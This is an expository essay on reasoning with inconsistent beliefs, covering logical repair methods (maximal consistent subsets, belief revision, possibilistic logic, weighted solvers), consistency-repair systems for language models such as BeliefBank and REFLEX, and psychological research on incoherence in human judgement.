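A measure of inconsistency can show how far a set of beliefs is from being consistent, but not which belief is wrong. Suppose someone believes that whales are fish, that whales are mammals, and that no mammal is a fish. Giving up any one of these would resolve the conflict, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one choice to another. Most methods rank the choices by how firmly the person holds each belief, so they keep the true beliefs only if the person is more confident in them than in the false ones.

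### What all the repairs have in common

In 1970, the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to reason from inconsistent beliefs without choosing among the repairs. It uses the maximal consistent subsets of the beliefs. These are the consistent parts that become inconsistent if any other belief from the set is added. The whale beliefs have three:

- Whales are fish, and no mammal is a fish.
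- Whales are mammals, and no mammal is a fish.
- Whales are fish, and whales are mammals.

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every one of these maximal consistent subsets. It accepts "whales are fish or mammals" but none of the three original beliefs. If the person also believes that whales live in the sea, the cautious reasoner accepts that too, because it is in every subset. A bolder reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. This avoids explosion, but it allows both "whales are fish" and "whales are not fish", so the reasoner can't safely combine its conclusions.

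The cautious method works badly for the author in the preface paradox. The author's 301 beliefs form a single conflict, so each maximal consistent subset leaves out one belief, and no claim in the book is in all of the subsets. So the author can no longer assert any of the claims, although each has a probability of 0.99. Yet the author must accept that at most one of the 300 claims is false, because every subset implies it, even though its probability is only about 0.2.

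### Giving some beliefs priority

The computer scientist Gerhard Brewka suggested in 1989 that people sort their beliefs into levels of reliability. They would keep as many beliefs from the top level as they can without contradiction, then add as many as they consistently can from the next level, and so on. Brewka called each possible result a preferred subtheory, and people may infer whatever follows from every preferred subtheory.

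Suppose a person believes that no mammal is a fish, that whales are mammals, and that whales are fish, in decreasing order of reliability. The person keeps the first two beliefs and infers that whales are not fish. If the two beliefs about whales were equally reliable, there would be two preferred subtheories, each containing one of them, and the person could infer only that whales are either mammals or fish, but not both.

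The theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the mid-1980s, covers a slightly different case, in which someone with consistent beliefs learns something that conflicts with them. As *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, the person first removes whatever conflicts with the new information and then adds it. The new information always takes priority over the old beliefs. According to *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026), the theory also requires that the result be consistent whenever the new information could be true, and that it not depend on how the information is worded.

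These rules don't determine what to remove. The choice is hard because a belief set in this theory includes everything that follows from the person's beliefs. Suppose someone believes that whales are fish and that whales live in the sea. They must then also believe that "either whales are fish or whales don't live in the sea", which follows from the first belief. When they learn that whales are not fish, this statement implies that whales don't live in the sea. They could therefore restore consistency by keeping the statement and giving up their true belief that whales live in the sea.

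One strategy within the theory, which *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) calls full-meet belief change, keeps only the beliefs common to all possible repairs. When the new information contradicts the old beliefs, only the new information and its consequences remain. Someone who believed that whales are fish and then learned that they are not would lose all their other beliefs, even unrelated ones such as those about Paris.

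Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", or how reluctant the person would be to give them up. A belief can't be more entrenched than something it implies, because giving up the implication means giving up the belief too. "A and B" is as entrenched as the less entrenched of A and B. In the example, the person accepted the odd "or" statement only because they thought whales were fish, so it is no more entrenched than that belief, and they give up both. They keep the belief about the sea if it is more entrenched.

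This solves the problem only for someone who already has a sensible ranking. Giving priority to new information also doesn't help much with language models. If a model answers three questions about whales in separate conversations, none of its answers is newer evidence than the others.

### Certainty levels

Possibilistic logic, which researchers developed in the 1980s, gives each belief a level of certainty from 0 to 1. An argument is as certain as its least certain premise, and a conclusion is as certain as the best argument for it. Lang, Dubois and Prade (1991), in *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, give an example with four beliefs about an election:

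- The hostages will be freed (0.8).
- If the hostages are freed, Peter will be elected (0.6).
- Peter will be the victim of a scandal (0.3).
- If there is a scandal, Peter will not be elected (0.9).

The argument that Peter will win has a certainty of 0.6, and the argument that he will lose has 0.3. The set's degree of inconsistency is 0.3, the certainty of the weakest belief in the conflict. One may infer only conclusions more certain than this, so one may still infer that Peter will win.

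New information can reverse a conclusion. *Automated reasoning using possibilistic logic* (Dubois, Lang and Prade, 1989) describes someone who concludes with certainty 0.6 that a meeting will not be quiet. They also believe that the later John arrives, the more certain it is that the meeting will be quiet. When they learn that John will arrive at 11 o'clock, they can infer with certainty 0.75 that it will be quiet. The degree of inconsistency is now 0.6, so the old conclusion no longer stands. Dubois and colleagues point out that the order of the certainty levels matters more than the exact numbers, and that this order has the same formal properties as Gärdenfors's entrenchment.

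The cut-off can also remove beliefs that have nothing to do with the conflict. If the person in the election example believed with certainty 0.2 that it will rain on polling day, they could no longer infer this, because 0.2 is below 0.3. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Brewka's method avoids it by adding every belief that is consistent with those already accepted.

Certainty levels also aren't probabilities, and treating them as probabilities can cause serious errors. Suppose the author in the preface paradox assigns certainty 0.99 to each of the 300 claims and 0.95 to the belief that the book contains an error. The degree of inconsistency is 0.95, so the author gives up the belief in an error and keeps all 300 claims. Because "A and B" is as certain as the less certain of the two, the author may also infer with certainty 0.99 that the whole book is free of errors, although the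 probability of that is about 0.05.

### Adding up the weights

Systems that repair the beliefs of language models usually add up weights instead of comparing levels. Each belief's weight is the model's confidence in it, and the rules connecting the beliefs have weights too. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then finds the consistent set of beliefs and rules with the greatest total weight.

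Suppose a model has confidence 0.6 that whales are fish and 0.8 that whales are mammals, and the rule that no mammal is a fish has weight 0.99. The table shows the total for each maximal consistent subset, and what happens if the model's confidence that whales are fish rises to 0.9:

| Belief given up | Weight kept, "whales are fish" at 0.6 | Weight kept, "whales are fish" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish | 1.79 | 1.79 |
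| Whales are mammals | 1.59 | 1.89 |
| No mammal is a fish | 1.40 | 1.70 |

If the model's confidence that whales are fish is 0.6, the solver correctly gives up that belief. If the confidence is 0.9, the solver gives up the true belief that whales are mammals, because it has no information about whales except the model's own confidence. The model's beliefs then become consistent but less accurate.

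Adding weights and ranking beliefs both give up the weakest belief in a single conflict like this one, but they can differ when conflicts overlap. Suppose the model again has confidence 0.6 that whales are fish, and has confidence 0.55 that whales have gills. Suppose there is also a second rule, with weight 0.99, that no mammal has gills. Giving up "whales are mammals" resolves both conflicts and loses a weight of 0.8. Keeping it means giving up the beliefs about fish and gills, which have a total weight of 1.15. The solver therefore gives up the true belief, while Brewka's method and possibilistic logic keep it.

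Several weak reasons can rightly outweigh a strong one, but adding raw confidences exaggerates the weak ones. A confidence of 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss, yet it adds 0.55 to the total. If the confidences are independent probabilities and both rules always hold, the relative probability of "mammals, not fish, no gills" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.144, and that of "not mammals, fish, gills" is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.066. A solver would find the more probable combination if it gave each belief a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the belief's probability. The belief that whales are mammals would then weigh 1.39, and the beliefs about fish and gills would weigh 0.41 and 0.20.

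Even these weights can mislead if one belief appears several times. Four wordings of "whales are fish", each at 0.6, would together weigh 1.62 and outweigh "whales are mammals". They would count as four pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same model and probably the same mistake.

### BeliefBank and REFLEX

*BeliefBank*, from 2021, was an early test of this approach. The researchers asked the question-answering model Macaw whether thousands of simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true. They stored each answer with the model's confidence, such as 0.9 that a poodle is a dog. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail" and "nothing is both a fish and a bird". After each batch of questions, a solver revised the stored answers to minimize the total penalty, without changing the model itself.

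In a second method, called feedback, the researchers reminded the model of three earlier answers before asking a new question. For example, Macaw said that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Consistency here is the share of applicable rules that the answers follow:

| | Factuality (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
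| Macaw's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Part of the gain in factuality comes from how the researchers built the test. They labelled some statements by hand and used the same rules to label the rest. The labels therefore mostly followed the rules already, so making the model's answers follow the rules would tend to bring them closer to the labels. Rules about what can't be true together are also well suited to correcting the model's main kind of mistake. It recognised about 98 percent of the true statements but also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom".

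The solver's successes and failures both came from adding up weights. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also a vertebrate. It had also answered that a pine is a tree, so giving up "a pine is a plant" would have broken other rules, and the solver correctly gave up "a pine is a vertebrate". But the solver also changed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because several weak rules linking traits such as having a tail and catching mice to cats together outweighed a strong rule against it. Feedback could also spread errors. When Macaw's wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal was fed back to it, it no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

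BeliefBank needed people to supply the rules. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model write its own. Their system, REFLEX, works on a multiple-choice question as follows:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. The model gives reasons that would make each statement true, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal", then reasons for those reasons, and so on.
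3. The model states whether it believes each statement and each step of reasoning, and how confident it is.
4. The system adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true, and a rule that exactly one option is right.
5. A solver finds the cheapest set of changes. It can reject a step of reasoning instead of changing a belief.

A typical question produced more than 350 statements and 80 rules. Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, with a model of 11 billion parameters:

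| | EntailmentBank | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, model alone | 87.0% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Consistency, with REFLEX | 96.1% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy, model alone | 79.4% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy, with REFLEX | 79.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. In BeliefBank, the solver had raised factuality by more than 16 points. The tests differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the different results is the source of the rules. BeliefBank's rules contained knowledge that people had checked, so enforcing them added information, while REFLEX could only work with what the model already believed.

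Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 percent of cases, the model failed to produce a needed rule. In roughly another 30 percent, false beliefs were too strong or the evidence against them was too weak. For example, the model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it assigned high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one, as in the whale example with the false belief at 0.9.

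### Repair with newer models

Some solver-based systems compare statements only in pairs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes ConCoRD, a 2022 system that generates several candidate answers to each question, estimates how strongly each pair of answers conflicts, and uses a solver to choose the best combination. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) sketches how ratings of triples could help a solver catch conflicts that appear only when three statements are considered together, but notes that the usual ways of translating such ratings for a solver distort the weights.

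He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use no rules. Their method, QXR, uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims could all be true. If not, QXR splits the group in half. If one half is inconsistent by itself, it searches that half. If neither is, the conflict must involve claims from both halves, so it narrows down one half while keeping the other fixed. Once QXR finds a minimal conflict, it deletes one of the conflicting claims, then repeats the process until the model classifies the remaining claims as consistent.

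He and colleagues tested QXR on collections of about 30 claims and compared it with asking a model once for the largest consistent part. The VitaminC dataset contains contradictory claims that often differ in a small detail. With QXR, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 96.8 percent of the VitaminC claims it should have kept, but when asked once it kept only 57.4 percent. Models often detected an inconsistency but deleted far too many claims. On the FEVER dataset, where the contradictions were often simpler, Opus 4.6 did slightly better when asked once, with 98.4 percent against 95.8 percent for QXR.

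These scores don't measure whether QXR keeps the true claim. When two claims contradict each other, deleting either is a smallest possible repair, and He and colleagues count all such repairs as equally good. They warn that automatic deletion could suppress a correct minority view. They suggest giving more weight to claims from reliable sources, but did not test this.

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) repaired a model's answers while the model worked through a case. They wrote 390 case files, each with facts, rules and several related questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the file, contradicted it or did neither. The model translated its answers into logic, and a solver checked whether they were all consistent. When they weren't, the solver identified the conflicting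 answers and the model proposed a repair.

The share of cases in which all answers were consistent rose from 56 to 94 percent, while the accuracy of individual answers changed little. Checking alone added 30 to 35 percentage points, and repair added another 5 to 10. The gain did not come from the models saying more often that a question was open.

Salla and colleagues choose among repairs by first minimising the number of earlier answers that the model withdraws. The theory of belief revision does the opposite and gives priority to new information. Neither rule is reliable here, because the order in which a model answers questions doesn't make any answer more or less likely to be true. If an early answer is wrong, minimising withdrawals tends to keep it and change later answers to match. The case file limits this problem, because the answers must also be consistent with facts that the system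 never gives up.

### Keeping the contradiction

It is also possible to leave conflicting beliefs in place and stop them from doing harm. In 1977, the philosopher Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that receives information from several people who may disagree. For any statement, someone may have told the computer that it is true, or that it is false, or both, or neither. Belnap treated these as four values and worked out how to reason with them:

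- "Not A" counts as told true if A has been told false, and the reverse.
- "A or B" counts as told true if at least one of them has been told true.
- "A and B" counts as told true only if both of them have been told true.

This blocks explosion. Suppose people have told the computer that Paris is in France, that it is not, and that the moon is not made of cheese. "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese" then counts as told true, because the part about Paris does. "Paris is not in France" also counts as told true, but "the moon is made of cheese" does not. The claim about the moon therefore doesn't follow from the other two statements, and the contradiction affects only beliefs about Paris.

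However, the same inference also fails where it would be useful. If the museum opens on Saturday or Sunday, and it doesn't open on Saturday, we would normally conclude that it opens on Sunday. Belnap's logic doesn't permit this, because people might have told the computer both that the museum opens on Saturday and that it doesn't.

The logic also doesn't always show where a conflict lies. If people tell the computer that whales are fish, that whales are mammals, and that whales are not both fish and mammals, then at least one of the statements "whales are fish" and "whales are mammals" must have the value "both", but the logic doesn't determine which.

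Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoning system of this kind with a related logic, using a language model to judge basic statements. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. In one example, the model could do neither for "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whether one counts indigenous peoples and Norse explorers. Their logic has nine values, to allow for cases where the model fails to answer either question properly, but only Belnap's four occurred in their tests.

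Allen and colleagues tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with proposed answers. When the two verdicts supported the same conclusion, the judge was more accurate than when it had to say "true" or "false", with an average F1 score about 0.06 higher. But it reached a clear verdict on only about 54 percent of the answers. Any method that skips hard questions is likely to look more accurate on the rest, and they did not compare theirs with a judge that skipped the same number of questions because of low confidence.

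The models both verified and refuted about 30 percent of the answers. On one of the two sets of questions, with step-by-step prompts, the figure was 59 percent for the GPT models and about 20 percent for the Claude models. Some of these contradictions may come from the prompts. The verification prompt told the model that its goal was not to find fault, while the refutation prompt told it to build a case against the answer. A model that follows these instructions closely could verify and refute the same answer without having contradictory beliefs.

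To show how the system keeps contradictions from spreading, Allen and colleagues gave it 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, such as that benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The system inferred 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o to judge each one. It found 92 contradictions between these statements and GPT-4o's judgements, including 25 about opioids that the rules implied were not addictive and 11 about beta-blockers that they implied were safe for people with asthma. These contradictions did not affect the other conclusions. But the system would have missed any false rule that GPT-4o also accepted, because it could find errors only where GPT-4o disagreed.

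Allen and colleagues regard a value of "both" as an accurate record of conflicting information, not an error to be repaired. This makes sense for a database that people will keep checking. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe Valium for several months can't act on "both", and would have to find out which of the two sources is right.

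## What do studies of human belief show about the cost of contradictions?

People also leave contradictions in place, usually because they haven't noticed them. There is little evidence that this does them much direct harm. But people who give incoherent answers are often less likely to know the right ones, so incoherence can help to show whose judgement to trust.

### Catching people in a contradiction

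It is hard to show that someone holds conflicting beliefs at the same time. One study found that people who gave more credence to the theory that Princess Diana was murdered also gave more to the theory that she faked her own death. Later work found that this correlation came almost entirely from people who rejected both theories. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) therefore sets three conditions for showing that someone holds conflicting beliefs. The person must have no chance to learn anything between answers, the answers must be beliefs and not guesses, and the person must accept that the answers conflict.

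Sommer and Lombrozo wrote four sets of three linked questions. The questions in one set were, in order, whether whales have hair, whether they are mammals, and whether every mammal has hair. Someone who answers "no, yes, yes" is inconsistent. In the first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one set, either in this order or in reverse. The reverse order brings the relevant facts to mind just before the question about whales' hair. People could answer "I don't know" to any question, and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

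In the original order, 20.5 percent of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 percent in the reverse order. Consistent answers were often wrong. Even in the reverse order, only 39 percent of people gave answers that were both consistent and correct. People then saw their three answers together and could change them. Those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to do so, and about 70 percent of everyone who made changes changed an answer that was causing a conflict.

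Some of these conflicts could be misunderstandings. If someone says that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks, they probably took the first question to be about species of duck. In the second experiment, 274 people answered one set of questions like this and one like the whale set. Among people who answered the duck-like set inconsistently, only 8 percent blamed their own answers, compared with 42 percent for the whale-like set. But 56 percent blamed the conflict in the whale-like set on how they had read the question, so more than half of those conflicts may not have been real.

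By the strictest count, 8 percent of the people in the second experiment gave inconsistent answers, wanted to change them and said the fault was in the answers. That is a lot for so few questions, and most people have thousands of beliefs, so nearly everyone probably has some that conflict.

### Beliefs in fragments

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, each consistent by itself, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. This would explain why people with contradictory beliefs don't believe everything, since no single fragment contains the whole contradiction.

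Robert Stalnaker has a similar view, and Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can be useful because the mistakes of an unreliable source of beliefs don't immediately spread to everything else a person believes. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a person's mind by which information is available to them for each purpose. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but can tell at once that "dreamt" does.

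Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments explain their results. If each fragment covers a topic, all three whale questions should fall in the same fragment. Fragments as small as single statements don't explain much. Sommer and Lombrozo instead think that people check consistency only among beliefs that come to mind together. On this view, beliefs are inconsistent by default, and any consistency needs explaining.

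Sommer and Lombrozo's objection is weaker against Elga and Rayo, whose account doesn't divide beliefs by topic. On that account, the information that whales are mammals may be available for a question about how to classify whales but not for one about their hair. This is very close to Sommer and Lombrozo's own explanation.

No one could check all their beliefs for contradictions anyway. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. These 3,000 beliefs make about 4.5 million pairs. At one second per pair, checking every pair would take 156 eight-hour days, although the paper's figure is more than six years. To catch conflicts like the one about whales, the person would have to check every group of three, which would take more than 400 years at the same rate.

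### How accurate memories can give incoherent answers

Probability judgements can be incoherent even when a person's information is good. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain this by noise in memory. Suppose someone remembers many past days, each marked as rainy or dry. To judge the chance of rain, they work out what share of the days were rainy, but they misread each mark with probability d. If the real share is p, their estimate will on average be

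(1 − 2d)p + d.

If d is 0.1, a real share of 0.9 gives an average estimate of 0.82, and a real share of 0.1 gives 0.18. The noise pulls estimates towards 0.5, which matches people's well-known tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

The formula also predicts which tests of coherence people will pass. For a statement and its negation, the two errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1 on average. Individual pairs can still add up to far more or less than 1, as they did in the election forecasts that Imannezhad and colleagues compared with GPT-5's. For n possibilities of which exactly one is true, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d, which rises with n. Experiments on people have found both patterns. A test that uses only negations can therefore miss this kind of error.

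Noise could also explain why people sometimes rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In the most famous example, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80 percent rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

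Suppose a person's memories support a probability of 0.10 for "bank teller" and 0.09 for the combination. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.18 and 0.172. If the person draws on 100 memories, each estimate typically varies by about 0.03, so the combination will get the higher estimate about 40 percent of the time.

In this simple version of the theory, the error can't occur more than half the time, but it did in the Linda experiment. Costello and Watts reply that experiments with better controls find rates of 10 to 50 percent. A later version of their theory allows higher rates by assuming that people make more mistakes when they recall combinations.

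Their best evidence comes from a sum that should equal 0:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

Noise biases all four estimates, but the sum adds two of the biases and subtracts the other two, so they should cancel. In the experiments, the sum calculated from people's answers did average close to 0. This would be a strange coincidence if people used an unrelated rule of thumb for each question.

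Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same average estimates without assuming that anyone misreads a memory. In their account, people remember or imagine a few cases, then hedge because they have so few. Suppose someone at a fair wonders whether they could knock a coconut off its stick. They imagine one throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. They could use the share of imagined throws as their estimate, or hedge by adding one made-up success and one made-up failure:

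| Event | Share of throws | Hedged estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The ball hits the coconut | 1 | 2/3 |
| It hits the coconut and knocks it off | 1 | 2/3 |
| It hits the coconut but doesn't knock it off | 0 | 1/3 |

The shares are coherent, but no one should be certain after imagining one throw. The hedged estimates are more sensible but incoherent, because the last two should add up to the first. If the chance of hitting the coconut is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, hedging reduces the expected squared error of the estimate of that chance from 1/6 to 1/18.

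The two theories are hard to tell apart. If someone imagines eight throws, this hedge shifts their average estimate exactly as much as misreading one memory in ten would. But the theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cold. In two experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the sampling theory fitted people's average answers to such questions better.

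The person at the fair could hedge and still be coherent, though Zhu and colleagues describe the hedge as giving up coherence for accuracy. They could treat the throw as having three possible results (a miss, a hit that leaves the coconut in place, and a hit that knocks it off) and add one made-up case of each. Their estimates would then be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 1 and give 3/4 for hitting the coconut at all. The incoherence comes from treating each question as a separate yes-or-no problem, which is easier because one doesn't need to know in advance which other questions will come up.

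### Whether incoherent people pay for it

Dutch books suggest that incoherence should lose people money. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature to find out whether it does, looking first for "money pumps". If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader could keep charging them a little to swap each item for one they prefer. None of the 107 articles the search found showed this happening to a real person.

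Some people choose one lottery ticket over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone prefers ticket A but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A and buy A back for $3, making $2. Of 1,036 articles reviewed, only four tested whether such people lost money. In one of the four, the share of inconsistent choices fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after nine rounds of trading.

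Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one was worth pursuing, a study in which people's hypothetical bets broke the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show there are none, and hardly any of the studies looked for them. Inconsistent choices became rarer when traders exploited them, which suggests that these choices were costly until people learned to avoid them. Most of the searches also concerned preferences, not beliefs.

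The main evidence about beliefs comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. Each person estimated how common the disease is, how accurate the test is, and how likely someone is to have cancer after a given result. A person's estimates are consistent if they obey Bayes' theorem. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

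However, the men's beliefs about the test also didn't explain whether they had taken it. If beliefs didn't affect the decision, inconsistent beliefs were unlikely to make it worse. The study is better evidence that consistent people can be wrong than that inconsistency is harmless.

### Using coherence to find people who know

Other researchers have used coherence to decide whose forecasts to trust. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013), giving more weight to coherent people improved on a simple average by up to 30 percent. Suppose two people give these probabilities for who was first to walk on the moon:

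| | Armstrong | Aldrin | One of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each person's first two numbers should add up to the third. The method replaces each person's numbers with the nearest coherent ones, then gives less weight to people who needed a larger correction. The first person's numbers need no correction, and the second person's become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the first person gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.18, the combined probability for Armstrong is 0.82. With equal weights, it would be 0.65.

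Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these experiments, in which 58 students answered questions on 60 topics, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They corrected everyone's answers first, so that any further gain would come only from the weights. The best weights reduced the average error by 21.4 percent. In a second set of experiments, with 2,858 people, the best reduction was 38.0 percent. The larger figure is less impressive because those people had to calculate probabilities from given figures, using Bayes' theorem or something like it, so coherent answers were close to being right by definition.

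The general knowledge questions are a better test because nothing in them gives away the answer. On these questions, weighting by coherence worked better when related questions were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without trying, while someone who is guessing will probably forget their earlier numbers and contradict them. When the questions are next to each other, a guesser can easily make the numbers add up. This fits Sommer and Lombrozo's finding that people become more consistent when they see related facts together.

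A person's coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to their accuracy on others. In the general knowledge experiments, weighting people by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped only slightly, and hardly at all when related questions appeared together. Coherence seems to show that someone knows a particular answer, not that they are reliable in general.

The method can also give high weights to people who know nothing. In the experiments with given figures, this happened with four people who answered 0.5 to every question, because their answers happened to be coherent. With the strongest weighting, groups of 100 sometimes did worse than groups of 25, because the larger groups were more likely to include one of these people. The original study got better results by leaving out the negation test, which answers of 0.5 always pass. That improvement fits Paleka and colleagues' finding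 that the test was a poor guide to the accuracy of language models.

These results come from fairly small groups of students or from artificial problems, but the method has also worked on a larger scale. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applied it to nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American election. Weights based partly on coherence made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate.

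*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) found a positive link between coherence and accuracy, whereas some earlier studies had found no consistent link. Collins and colleagues think those studies had too few participants and measured coherence and accuracy in different ways. The accuracy scores counted every error, while the coherence scores let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Collins and colleagues used the Bayesian sampler to show how the earlier studies could have missed a link. In that model, people who draw more samples tend to be both more accurate and more coherent.

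These findings are compatible with the review by Arkes and colleagues. Incoherence can be a sign of harmful ignorance even if it does little harm itself. If so, making someone's answers consistent won't give them the knowledge they lack.

### A trade-off between accuracy and coherence

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that trying to be coherent can even make people less accurate. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, he argues that people with limited time and memory often have to choose between ways of thinking that promote one or the other. He gives an example of judging which of two cities is larger, using five clues in order of reliability. A higher number suggests a larger city:

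| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A simple rule, stopping at the first clue that separates two cities, ranks C first, B second and A third. These judgements are consistent, but C ranks first because of a single clue, and the rule doesn't use three others on which C comes last.

A more careful rule is to keep checking clues until one city leads by two. Someone using this rule would judge A larger than B and B larger than C. But C beats A on the first two clues, so they would stop there and judge C larger than A, which can't be true if the other two judgements are.

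Thorstad expects the second rule to be more accurate in many settings, because requiring a larger lead makes it more like counting all the clues, which often works well. He doesn't test this. Counting all five clues would also give a consistent order here, with A first, B second and C third. The inconsistency comes from stopping early to save effort, so the trade-off applies mainly to people who can't consider everything.

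In a second example, which doesn't depend on clues, you buy cereal for your aunt every week. You think hard about what she would like, then rely on your memory of that judgement until it seems time to think again. Meanwhile, the boxes of her usual brand get smaller and more expensive. When you reconsider, you conclude that she would now prefer another brand, although last week you judged the opposite and nothing has changed since. If you also believe that her preference hasn't changed since last week, your judgements conflict. You could avoid this by using a quick rule every week, such as always going by quality, but you would keep buying what is now the worse choice.

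The best reply uses the theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. For example, the person at the fair could replace 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 with 7/9, 5/9 and 2/9, which would lower their total squared error by about 0.037 however the throw turned out. So it seems that no one should ever have to give up accuracy to become more coherent.

Thorstad answers that the theorem compares finished sets of credences and ignores how people arrive at them. To make the correction, the person at the fair has to notice that the three questions are related and do the arithmetic, effort they could have spent imagining more throws. This answer is good when related beliefs are scattered across memory, but much weaker when they are already side by side and easy to correct. A person could use whatever method is most accurate and then fix the conflicts they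 notice. Thorstad doesn't object to this in general, but he doubts that coherence should take priority over every other goal even at that stage.

Removing an inconsistency among yes-or-no beliefs can make more of them false, even when the correction is easy. Suppose the cities are in the order A, B, C from largest to smallest. The careful rule then makes only one mistake, judging C larger than A. Reversing the judgement that A is larger than B would also make the three judgements consistent, but two of them would then be false.
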